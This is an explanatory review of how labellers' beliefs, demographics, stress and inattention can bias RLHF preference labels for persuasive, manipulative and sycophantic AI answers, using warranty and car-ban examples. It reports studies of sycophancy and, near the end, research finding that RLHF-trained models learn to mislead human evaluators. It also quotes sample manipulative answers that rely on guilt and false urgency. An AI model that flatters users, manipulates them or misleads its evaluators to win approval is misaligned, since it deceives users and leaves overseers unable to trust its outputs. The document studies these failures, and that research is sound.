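# How labellers' own characteristics bias preference labels for persuasive and manipulative AI text

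## What does a preference label record?

A preference label records which of two language model outputs a person judged better. Companies that build chat assistants collect these labels in bulk and use them to shape how their models write. The person judging is called a labeller (or annotator, rater, judge or evaluator in some studies), and may be a paid contractor or an ordinary user of the product. Much of the work is routine, such as choosing the clearer of two summaries. It gets harder when the outputs are the sort of text that changes people's minds. The choice may then depend on what the labeller already believed, how they write, how much they know, and whether they spot the techniques used in the text.

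A labeller's characteristics could bias their labels, which could in turn bias the reward model, a second model that learns from the labels to score new outputs. An assistant trained against those scores could then pick up habits of persuasion that nobody asked for. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, count biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Few studies test this whole chain of effects. Most test a single link, and a solid result about one link can leave the others open.

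### From one choice to a trained model

In an invented example, somebody who has bought a £300 washing machine asks a chat assistant whether to add the shop's extended warranty. The assistant writes two answers. Answer A compares the warranty's price with the cover it adds and recommends against buying the warranty. Answer B describes a flooded kitchen and a family with no clean clothes, mentions that the offer closes tonight, and recommends buying. A labeller reads both answers and picks one.

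Developers ask labellers to choose between answers because they have no formula for a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The interface may let labellers say how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but reward-model training often keeps only which answer they preferred. The label is also relative, so it doesn't show whether both answers were wrong or both were fine.

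The next stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, laid out the usual sequence. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on example answers, then trains a reward model on the comparisons to predict which output labellers would prefer. Finally, the developer trains the language model against the reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last step: the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. No labeller needs to read those responses because the reward model stands in for the labellers, including on prompts about pensions or vaccines that none of them saw.

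The InstructGPT paper also relied mainly on labellers' ratings to evaluate the finished models. If labellers share a weakness for a persuasive tactic, their ratings will probably reward it in evaluation as well as in training, rather than reveal the bias.

Current models are trained on more than human labels. Lambert notes that many teams use feedback from other AI models instead of human labels, and that the exact balance in the latest systems is unknown. OpenAI describes combining several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. So a taste that is clear in the labels may affect the trained model strongly or weakly, depending on how much weight those labels are given.

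### Turning choices into scores

The reward model gives each answer a single number. To connect numbers with choices, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers one answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind. With $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two scores:

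$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Turned round, the formula gives the score gap that matches an observed split:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1 - P}$$

Suppose 100 labellers read the two warranty answers and 60 prefer A. The gap between the answers' scores is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An even split would give a gap of zero, and a 90–10 split would give a gap of about 2.20. Scores of 3.41 and 3.00 fit the labels exactly as well as 0.41 and 0, because only the gap affects the fit.

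Training finds this gap by penalising bad predictions. For each label, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. If the reward model predicts 50% for A, the average penalty over the 100 labels is 0.693. A prediction of 60% lowers it to 0.673, the minimum for these labels, and an overconfident 90% raises it to 0.984.

A gap of 0.41 could come from 100 people who are all torn, each of whom would pick A about 60% of the time. It could also come from 60 people who always pick A, because they distrust sales talk, and 40 who always pick B. Whom the developer recruits makes no difference if everyone is torn in this way. But in the divided group, recruiting 75 distrustful labellers and 25 of the others raises the gap to ln 3, about 1.10, even though the answers are unchanged. Distinguishing the two cases requires labeller-level data,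 which records each person's choices separately, and enough choices per person to show a pattern.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) questions why the Bradley-Terry formula, which was originally used to model matches between players in games, should be used to convert comparisons of text into rewards. A chess player meets many opponents, but a given machine-written answer may appear in just one comparison, so the data don't directly show how often it would win. The reward model has to estimate this from what the winning answers in many different pairs have in common. If appeals to guilt win often enough, the model gives them higher scores wherever they appear, and optimisation can amplify even a small increase.

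In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind the arithmetic: each labeller has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling recovers the true signal when labellers disagree. They think these assumptions hold reasonably well when one answer is plainly better, but much less well for judgements about values.

### Persuasive, manipulative, sycophantic

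A persuasive output is text that tends to change what its reader believes or intends, whether by good reasons or bad ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. What it calls rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the reader's scrutiny.

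An output can be highly persuasive in this way and still be entirely honest. Suppose Answer A reads: "The warranty costs £120 and runs for three years from purchase. The maker already covers the first two, so you would pay £120 for one extra year." A reader who was about to buy may well change their mind. If the figures are right, nothing in the answer is misleading, and it persuades through steps the reader can check.

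A manipulative output changes beliefs or choices by means that weaken or bypass the reader's own judgement. Answer B might read, "A parent who cared wouldn't risk it, and after tonight it will be too late." This need not contain a false statement, since the offer may really end tonight, but it relies on guilt and hurry. Akbulut and colleagues list exploiting mental shortcuts and misrepresenting information as typical means, and treat deception, which causes false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses that in the most dangerous and effective kinds, people do not fully realise how or why their judgement is shifting. This matters for labels because labellers can only mark down a technique they notice.

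The boundary is not sharp. A vivid account of a flood could be fair warning if the machine has a known fault. The DeepMind definition also refers to deliberate subversion, and it is unclear what would count as deliberate in a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this problem by defining persuasion and deception through observable outputs and their effects. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a reason for leaving intent out. A system that learned from human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people say are best, so it could produce misleading answers without intending to. Under the definition used here, an output is manipulative because of the means it uses, regardless of what produced it.

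Sycophancy is agreement with the user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. Suppose the buyer also says, mistakenly, that the warranty gives three years on top of the maker's two. An assistant that replies "Exactly, three more years for £120 is a bargain" is being sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes this agreement from sycophantic praise. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, repeating the 5 is agreement, while "You are fantastic" is praise, whether or not the sum is right. The term is also used more broadly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who want to make you happy in the short term regardless of the long-term consequences.

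*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, counts agreement as sycophantic only when the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. If the buyer had understood the warranty correctly, agreeing would have been the right answer.

### What would make a label biased?

People who call a preference label biased may have any of three complaints in mind:

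- The label departs from a known right answer. A labeller prefers the reply that promises three extra years, and the warranty document says otherwise.
- The labels depart from what a wider population would choose. A developer recruits mostly people who distrust shops, and the labels lean towards A more than the public would.
- The label departs from what the same labeller would choose on reflection. A tired labeller falls for the guilt in B and, the next morning, would rather have had the figures.

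For factual prompts, the natural standard is the correct answer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human error from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), takes this approach and assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in theory, even if labellers cannot see it immediately.

That assumption fits badly with a prompt such as "Should voting be compulsory?" Besides valid, partly valid, invalid and unsupported claims, the labelling scheme of Bhattacharjee and colleagues has categories for contested claims, religious or value-based claims, and personal experiences that no outsider can verify. On a value question, a labeller who prefers the essay that matches their politics has made no demonstrable error. A pool of labellers can still be lopsided, so it is more useful to compare the pool with a population than to look for individual errors. Somebody must then choose that population,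 which could be the adults of one country or everyone who uses the product. Many political answers also contain factual claims, about turnout for example, that can be checked in the ordinary way.

For personal advice, the most fitting standard is the choice the person would make on reflection. Majority taste is a poor guide to what someone deciding whether to leave a job needs to hear, and the facts rarely settle the question. Irving and Askell similarly describe human values as roughly whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". They imagine someone who has learned of their own biases, has all the world's knowledge and can think for as long as they like. Philosophers call the resulting state reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell concede that real people may not have a rational self beneath their biases, and they expect people to disagree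 with each other even after full reflection.

Nobody can observe that ideal judgement, so researchers look for signs of its absence. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One labeller scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. The team classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning responses with no real preference behind them, and 14 as preferences the labeller had formed on the spot. These shares apply only to cases the team selected for inconsistency. Consistent scores are also weak evidence of ideal judgement, because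 a labeller who is always won over by flattery would score consistently too.

### The labeller and the person addressed

A contractor who labels the warranty answers has no new washing machine and no deadline tonight, so the guilt in answer B is aimed at someone else. That distance might help the contractor recognise the pressure, or it might make B seem warm and harmless. The buyer knows their own finances and family far better than the contractor does, but is also the person under pressure.

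Preference datasets differ in whose judgements they record. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Anthropic asked the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, while Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users. In April 2025 OpenAI also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as a reward signal, and later acknowledged that such feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

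Paid labellers can also act as users. In author-coupled labelling, the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, so someone who put an opinion into the prompt can reward the model for agreeing. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether different people should do the two jobs for this reason. Splitting them is difficult in practice because a conversation of several turns has to continue in real time, and the person writing the messages would have to wait for someone else to choose between the replies.

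### When the text changes the judge

Persuasive text is a special case because it can change how the labeller judges it. A labeller who compares two arguments about warranties may form a new opinion of warranties, and they judge the arguments partly by that opinion. By contrast, comparing two recipes for length does not change a labeller's idea of length.

Some of this change is desirable. A labeller who learns from answer A that the warranty buys only one extra year, and prefers A as a result, has produced a good label. A change of mind is therefore not in itself evidence of bias. Akbulut and colleagues face the same ambiguity when they measure shifts in belief and behaviour. They call the result persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy because both legitimate persuasion and manipulation can cause such shifts.

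Persuasive text can change the beliefs of the labeller who judges it, which complicates the evidence. Suppose that labellers who chose response B, which argues for buying a warranty, turn out to think warranties are worth the money. They may have picked B because they already agreed with it, or they may agree because B convinced them. A survey taken after the labelling can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers studying self-agreement (the tendency to prefer the output that matches one's own belief) need to record beliefs beforehand. Asking labellers to reconsider has a similar weakness, because if B left a lasting impression, they may endorse it again a week later for the same bad reasons.

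The labeller characteristics that might matter are beliefs, writing style, demographic group, expertise and momentary state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists culture, expertise, fatigue and demographics as sources of variation in human judgements, along with the instructions and interface design. Prior beliefs could make an argument the labeller agrees with look stronger than it is, and a familiar dialect or tone could make a text easier to trust. Expertise affects whether the labeller can check A's sums, and a tired labeller may not try. Demographic group is the hardest characteristic to interpret because it tends to correlate with all the others. A gap between older and younger labellers, for example, might reflect differences in their beliefs or in their experience of owning washing machines.

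## How much does it matter who labels?

How much the choice of labellers changes a reward model depends on how much labels vary with labellers' characteristics and on which mix of people the developer hires. Existing research examines how these characteristics affect labels, but hardly any of it uses persuasive outputs. Most researchers have asked people to rate how offensive a comment is or how harmful a request is, or to choose what somebody in a dilemma should do, so their results give only a rough idea of how large the effects would be for persuasive text.

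### Who the labellers are

Leading AI developers publish very little about the people who label for them. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documentation of six model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, for answers to ten questions. One was how the developer hired, selected and trained its labellers, and whether it aimed for particular demographics. Developers mostly described the labelling task and gave few details about how they chose and trained labellers, or how labellers' backgrounds might influence the data. For the first version of Claude, Chalkidis could rely only on two papers Anthropic published in 2022.

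Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite the same audit and conclude more bluntly that developers of major models practically stopped reporting labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the labellers behind a current model lean towards one view, or correct for it if they do. Survey researchers correct for a lopsided sample by giving more weight to under-represented groups, which requires knowing who is in the sample.

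Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use press reports to describe large AI companies that rely on outside vendors, often with concentrated teams and low pay. They also cite Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

Managers and clients often decide which values the labels should reflect, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Near-unanimous labels may mean that labellers followed the same guidelines rather than that they agreed with each other.

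Developers who replace labellers with a language model still need to know whose judgements it reproduces. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with human annotators on rating the politeness of work emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. When the researchers didn't tell the models whose perspective to take, every model's ratings were closest to those of annotators with a college education. Most models' ratings were also closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. For models without instruction tuning, the gap between how closely they matched White and Black annotators was equivalent to shifting more than a third of the predicted ratings by one step on a five-point scale. The corresponding gap for gender was close to zero.

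### What the data need to record

To measure labeller bias, a developer needs to link each label to the person who gave it and record that person's beliefs or background before the task. Several people also have to judge the same texts, because differences between their labels might otherwise come from differences between the texts they saw.

Ordinary preference data rarely meet these conditions. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public datasets contain either one person's label for each comparison or a single merged label. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, originally gave only the average of five people's scores, and its makers added the individual scores later. With individual scores, researchers who study persuasion could see whether an emotional answer got a middling average because everyone found it passable or because some people loved it and others hated it.

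DEMO, the collection that Occhipinti and colleagues used, comes closer. The part they kept has 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 annotators, along with each annotator's gender, age, race and education. That's about six ratings per text, or about three per gender, so researchers can measure average differences across thousands of texts but learn little about any one text.

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, includes repeated scores that let Ghafouri and colleagues check how consistent each labeller was. The more widely used training datasets rarely allow this. They also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. PluriHarms can show whether a person's sense of harm depends on wording, but it contains no choices between two answers.

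*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, uses analysis and experiments to illustrate that standard collection methods can't learn certain preferences. For instance, a labeller who would favour an argument from religious duty can't show it if neither answer makes one.

Results from Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, suggest that labellers may often have to choose between replies that recommend the same action. They gave 25 models a set of everyday dilemmas, told them to commit to one course of action, and sampled 20 replies from each model. On dilemmas that split human raters evenly, more than 91% of a model's replies recommended the same action on average. At 91%, two replies from one model recommend different actions only about one time in six. In the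 other five cases, both replies take the same side, so a labeller can't favour the one that shares their view and has to choose on something else, such as tone.

### Separating the labeller from the text

Suppose labellers compare short essays on yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre or whether voting should be compulsory. In every pair, essay A argues for yes and essay B argues for no. Researchers could describe the choices with a multilevel model, a regression that estimates effects for texts and for people at the same time:

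$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = q_j + h_i + b\,s_{ij}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that labeller $i$ prefers essay A in pair $j$, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that choice. The other terms are:

- $q_j$, the text term: how much better A is than B in general, perhaps because it has better evidence.
- $h_i$, the labeller term: a personal habit that applies whatever the topic, such as a taste for upbeat essays that argue for change.
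- $s_{ij}$, the similarity between labeller and text: +1 if the labeller would answer yes to the question, −1 if they would answer no, and 0 if they have no view.
- $b$, the strength of self-agreement.

Only the last term of the equation, $b\,s_{ij}$, describes self-agreement. A well-argued essay appeals to both camps, which raises $q_j$. A labeller who likes arguments for change prefers A on every topic, which raises $h_i$. With self-agreement, the same essay does better among people who share its conclusion, and the same labeller switches between A and B as the topics change. To measure $b$, researchers therefore need people from both camps to judge the same pairs, and they need each person to judge some topics where they would say yes and some where they would say no. Adding similarity terms for dialect or tone helps to distinguish people who like an essay's conclusion from people who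 like its style.

A positive $b$ can reflect knowledge as well as error. Supporters of a car ban may know more about air pollution, and may prefer essay A because they can tell that its figures are right. Researchers can use the model to detect that preferences depend on who is reading, but they need other evidence to explain why.

The pattern can easily disappear when a developer pools the labels. Suppose half the labellers support the car ban and half oppose it, and all of them compare two equally good essays, one for the ban and one against. If each group prefers the essay on its own side 65% of the time, $b$ is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, but each essay wins exactly 50% of the pooled comparisons.

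Now suppose the developer hires four supporters of the ban for every opponent. Supporters contribute 0.8 × 65% = 52 percentage points to A's total, and opponents contribute 0.2 × 35% = 7, so A wins 59% of the time. The table gives the results for several mixes, with the score gap a Bradley-Terry reward model would need to match them.

| Supporters : opponents | Comparisons won by essay A | Score gap in A's favour |
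|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 60 : 40 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 80 : 20 | 59% | 0.36 |
| 100 : 0 | 65% | 0.62 |

As with the warranty answers, only the hiring differs between the rows.

In author-coupled labelling, where the labeller also wrote the prompt, balanced hiring cancels out opposing political leanings but not a preference for agreement that both sides share. Suppose each labeller's prompt reveals their opinion of the car ban, and one answer agrees with it. Supporters and opponents both choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time. A reward model that reads the prompt along with the answer can learn to give agreement a bonus of 0.62, even though the pool is perfectly balanced on the ban.

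Researchers need a fair amount of data to find such effects. A labeller might pick the essay on their own side in 13 of 20 pairs, or 65%, but coin tosses would give 13 or more about 13% of the time. A multilevel model handles this by combining evidence across labellers and pulling the estimates for those with few choices towards the average. It can also let $b$ vary from person to person, which matters if a small group of partisans accounts for most of the effect.

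### How much do demographics explain?

Groups of labellers differ on average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sap and colleagues showing that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic. Beck (2025) reports in *Improving Annotation Quality* that hate speech labels in a large-sample experiment varied significantly with the annotator's first language.

Demographics are still a weak guide to how a particular person will label. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work by Orlikowski and colleagues and by Sorensen and colleagues, which found that raters' demographics predicted their judgements less well than their past labels or values did.

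A common measure of predictive power is the share of variance that a characteristic explains, where 100% would mean that it determined every label. This share tends to look small even when an effect is large enough to matter. In the car-ban example, the two camps differ by 30 percentage points in how often they choose essay A, but a labeller's camp explains only 9% of the variance in choices because individual choices remain quite unpredictable. The same effect can still clearly tilt the labels from a pool of 80 supporters and 20 opponents towards the essay that supporters prefer.

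The shares shrink much further when researchers record demographics instead of beliefs. Suppose 60% of older labellers and 40% of younger ones support the ban, and age has no other influence. Older labellers then choose essay A 53% of the time (0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 35%) and younger ones 47%. The 30-point gap between the camps becomes a 6-point gap between age groups, and age explains only about 0.4% of the variance. A study that recorded age but not opinions could easily miss an effect this small. So when researchers find that demographics explain almost nothing, they haven't shown that labellers' beliefs are unimportant.

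In a 2026 study, Taubenfeld and colleagues had 550 people give over 23,000 judgements on 2,262 of their dilemmas. Every dilemma offered one action that fitted a trait (assertiveness, empathy, emotion regulation or impulsiveness) and one that went against it. In one, a flash sale on a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the traveller hasn't yet checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone who rated it advised waiting. For each demographic group, the team calculated a support rate, the share of judgements that favoured the action fitting the trait.

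Support rates differed little between groups. Raters from England and from the US both supported the assertive action 49% of the time and the empathetic one 42% of the time. Men and women differed by at most two points on every trait. Among the bigger groups, the largest gap was in empathy, where raters aged 18 to 34 were at 47% and the older groups at 41% or 42%. That gap might be real, but each rater supplied about 40 judgements on average, so a few unusual people could also have produced it.

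The null result applies only to a group's general inclination, because a support rate averages over hundreds of dilemmas. That inclination corresponds to the labeller term $h_i$ rather than to the similarity term. Suppose older raters advised assertiveness towards landlords and caution towards bosses, while younger raters advised the reverse. Both groups could have a support rate of 49% and still disagree about every dilemma involving a landlord. The pool was also fairly uniform, with fewer than one judgement in ten coming from outside England and the US. The raters were choosing what somebody should do, so they had no persuasive wording to react to. I expect political essays to divide people more than advice about a flash sale does, but this study can't show whether they do.

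Guessing about individuals from group averages is a separate mistake, and language models make it easy to do at scale. Some researchers prompt a model to answer as a member of a demographic group, hoping to simulate labellers they haven't hired. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated a Reddit comment about abortion laws after being told to answer as a woman. It put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Of the four women who had rated the comment, two chose that option, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". Across the whole study, adding a demographic profile tended to move models' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of the minority groups they were supposed to imitate.

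Even a robust gap between groups can arise because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. If older and younger labellers tend to read the word differently, their labels will differ even when they want the same things from an assistant. In that case the developer needs a clearer question, because changing the mix of labellers won't solve the problem.

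### Do people repeat their own judgements?

A multilevel model can estimate a labeller's leaning only if that leaning is reasonably stable. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this in PluriHarms with pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The same person's two harm ratings differed by more than 30 points on the 100-point scale in 16.7% of cases, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, the maximum, and a reworded version at 0.

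The less consistent half of the labellers also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, so these inconsistencies would not average out over a large pool as random ones mostly would. When the team removed the highly inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who removed such labellers as a routine data-quality step could change nearly one verdict in five without meaning to favour anybody's values.

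Removing inconsistent labellers may not improve the verdicts, because it might favour severe raters rather than careful ones. Someone who rates almost every request near 100 will look very consistent, since the scale leaves little room for their ratings to differ. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Their result also concerns ratings of requests, and people might be more consistent when they compare two answers side by side.

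Developers couldn't easily avoid the problem by hiring different people, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained little or none of the variation in how consistent labellers were. This is compatible with the evidence that background affects labels, since groups can differ on average in what they prefer even if each includes erratic labellers.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold their preferences. The test builds on experiments by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

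Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After ten of the choices, Wu showed participants one response on a new page and asked them to explain why they had selected it. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected. The page had no "A" or "B" label, and participants couldn't go back to the pair.

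Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The remaining explanations are more ambiguous than the headline figure. Of these, 42 (21% of all swaps) drew on the response that Wu had swapped in, as in the Lucifer example. Another 69 (34.5%) matched the response the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that the participant remembered their choice and hadn't looked closely at the page. The other 71 were too vague to trace to either response. Wu used language models to sort the explanations and checked the results by hand.

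The swap happened after participants had chosen, so it didn't change any labels. Wu also didn't ask people to judge the same pair twice, which would have tested stability more directly. The experiment does cast doubt on written explanations as a safeguard. A developer who asks labellers to justify their choices, hoping to catch those who were swayed by a guilt-laden answer, may get fluent reasons that had nothing to do with the choice.

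Replacing human labellers with models introduces another problem, because models often abandon their choices under mild pressure, even though they usually keep track of what they chose. Wu had 15 language models choose between responses, then calmly and falsely told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. But when Wu described the choice correctly, said the other response was much better and asked for a second look, the typical model changed its choice in 91.4% of cases.

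Reward models can tolerate some instability in labels. Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of its labels. With 10% reversed, accuracy on new pairs fell by less than one percentage point. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small reward model, and about 33% for a larger one. Random errors like these weaken what the reward model learns without favouring any particular kind of answer. Errors would teach it to prefer flattery or appeals to fear only if they consistently favoured such answers.

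The design of the task can push labels in a particular direction. In the hate-speech experiment that Beck describes, labels changed significantly depending on whether two classification questions appeared on one screen or two. Annotators also became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. In a separate study, Beck and co-workers gave annotators suggested labels that supposedly came from an AI system. Annotators corrected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the right value themselves, and those who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate.

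The effects of layout and item order can look like differences between labellers. If a developer's British contractors use a newer interface than its Indian contractors, a gap between the two groups' labels may have nothing to do with nationality. Randomly assigning layouts and item order lets researchers separate these effects from differences between labellers.

### Could stress bias a whole pool?

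Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions might also push labels in one direction. They focus on what they call rater state, meaning a labeller's current mood, attention and ability to regulate emotion. After a morning of reading messages about self-harm, a labeller might prefer a reply that only offers comfort over one that also suggests seeing a doctor. They present this as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence that it has happened to preference labellers.

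Their arithmetic shows why it would matter if it did. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a labeller in an ordinary state prefers the purely comforting reply, let $\delta$ be the change in that probability under stress, and let $f$ be the share of labels that people make under stress. The pooled probability is then:

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If stress raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply by 15 percentage points and affects 20% of labels, the pooled preference for that reply rises by 3 points. Starting from an even split, the comforting reply then gets 53% of the choices and a score advantage of about 0.12. In the earlier example, a pool of 60 supporters and 40 opponents of the car ban produced the same lean, but here it comes from stress, not opinions.

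Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. It might not make the estimate much more precise either, because people who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may drift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 labellers in teams of 200. If the correlation within teams were 0.1, their labels would provide about as much information as labels from 48 independent people. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among preference labellers.

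The idea that strain might affect preference labels is worth taking seriously because of evidence from related jobs. Researchers and journalists have documented sustained psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, along with repeated exposure to violence, high daily quotas and little mental health support. It is unclear how often the same people also compare chatbot answers, or whether strain affects their choices when they do.

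Developers could test this hypothesis with records they may already hold. If it is right, labellers' preference for unconditional validation should grow with their exposure to distressing content. It should also appear mainly on prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss, and hardly at all on requests for neutral information. The hypothesis loses support if labels stay stable once researchers account for changes in topic, model version and instructions. Outsiders can look for the expected style in finished models, but finding it is much weaker evidence, because a company may have trained its assistant to be warm on purpose.

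## Do labellers reward convincing answers that are wrong?

Hiring a balanced mix of labellers can't correct for a bias that nearly all of them share. If most people take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, confident answers will win more comparisons whoever does the labelling. Researchers can't tell from the labels alone whether an answer won because of its tone or its quality, so they need to know independently which answers are right.

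The two main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much weaker than today's. Both measured whether people notice errors, but neither recorded which of two answers they preferred. They are still the best starting point, because any differences between labellers are in addition to whatever errors all labellers tend to miss.

### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first examined how different errors affect people's overall quality scores. One group of crowdworkers scored news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and details that misrepresented the prompt had a much smaller effect.

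In a second experiment the team varied the tone. A hidden instruction told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, or else cautiously and uncertainly. Other versions asked for technical language or for words suited to a child. Crowdworkers saw the answers without these instructions and marked the errors they found. To estimate the true error rates, the authors carefully checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves. These are the shares of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

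| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The authors found less than twice as many factual errors as the crowdworkers in cautious answers, but eleven times as many in assertive ones. Complex language made little difference to what crowdworkers reported, so they missed errors mainly because of the confident tone.

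The authors checked only about 60 outputs per version, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three outputs. The gap between crowdworkers and authors on assertive answers is far too large for the small sample to explain, but part of it may come from how the team merged the labels. Each output got the most common verdict of four people, with ties split. If each person had a 30% chance of spotting an error, the merged labels would record it only about 22% of the time.

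Crowdworkers also let a general impression affect their specific judgements. They rightly called an answer to a different prompt irrelevant, but they were also more likely to call it factually wrong, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. An answer that makes a good first impression might benefit from the same habit.

A third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and these ratings correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean people reward assertiveness or that good answers seem more assertive. The experiment with hidden instructions is better evidence because the researchers changed the tone themselves.

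### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training a model to maximise a stand-in for human approval. People judged the model's outputs before and after RLHF on one reading task and one programming task, both with known right answers.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The team recruited 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right. At 250 words a minute, reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes.

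For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged Python programs written for problems from the APPS benchmark. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

The team used two small models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with about seven billion parameters. For reading, they trained two versions of the model against different reward models. They trained the task-specific reward model on people's earlier verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming reward used no human labels. A program earned it by passing the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests. This simulated reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with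 each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

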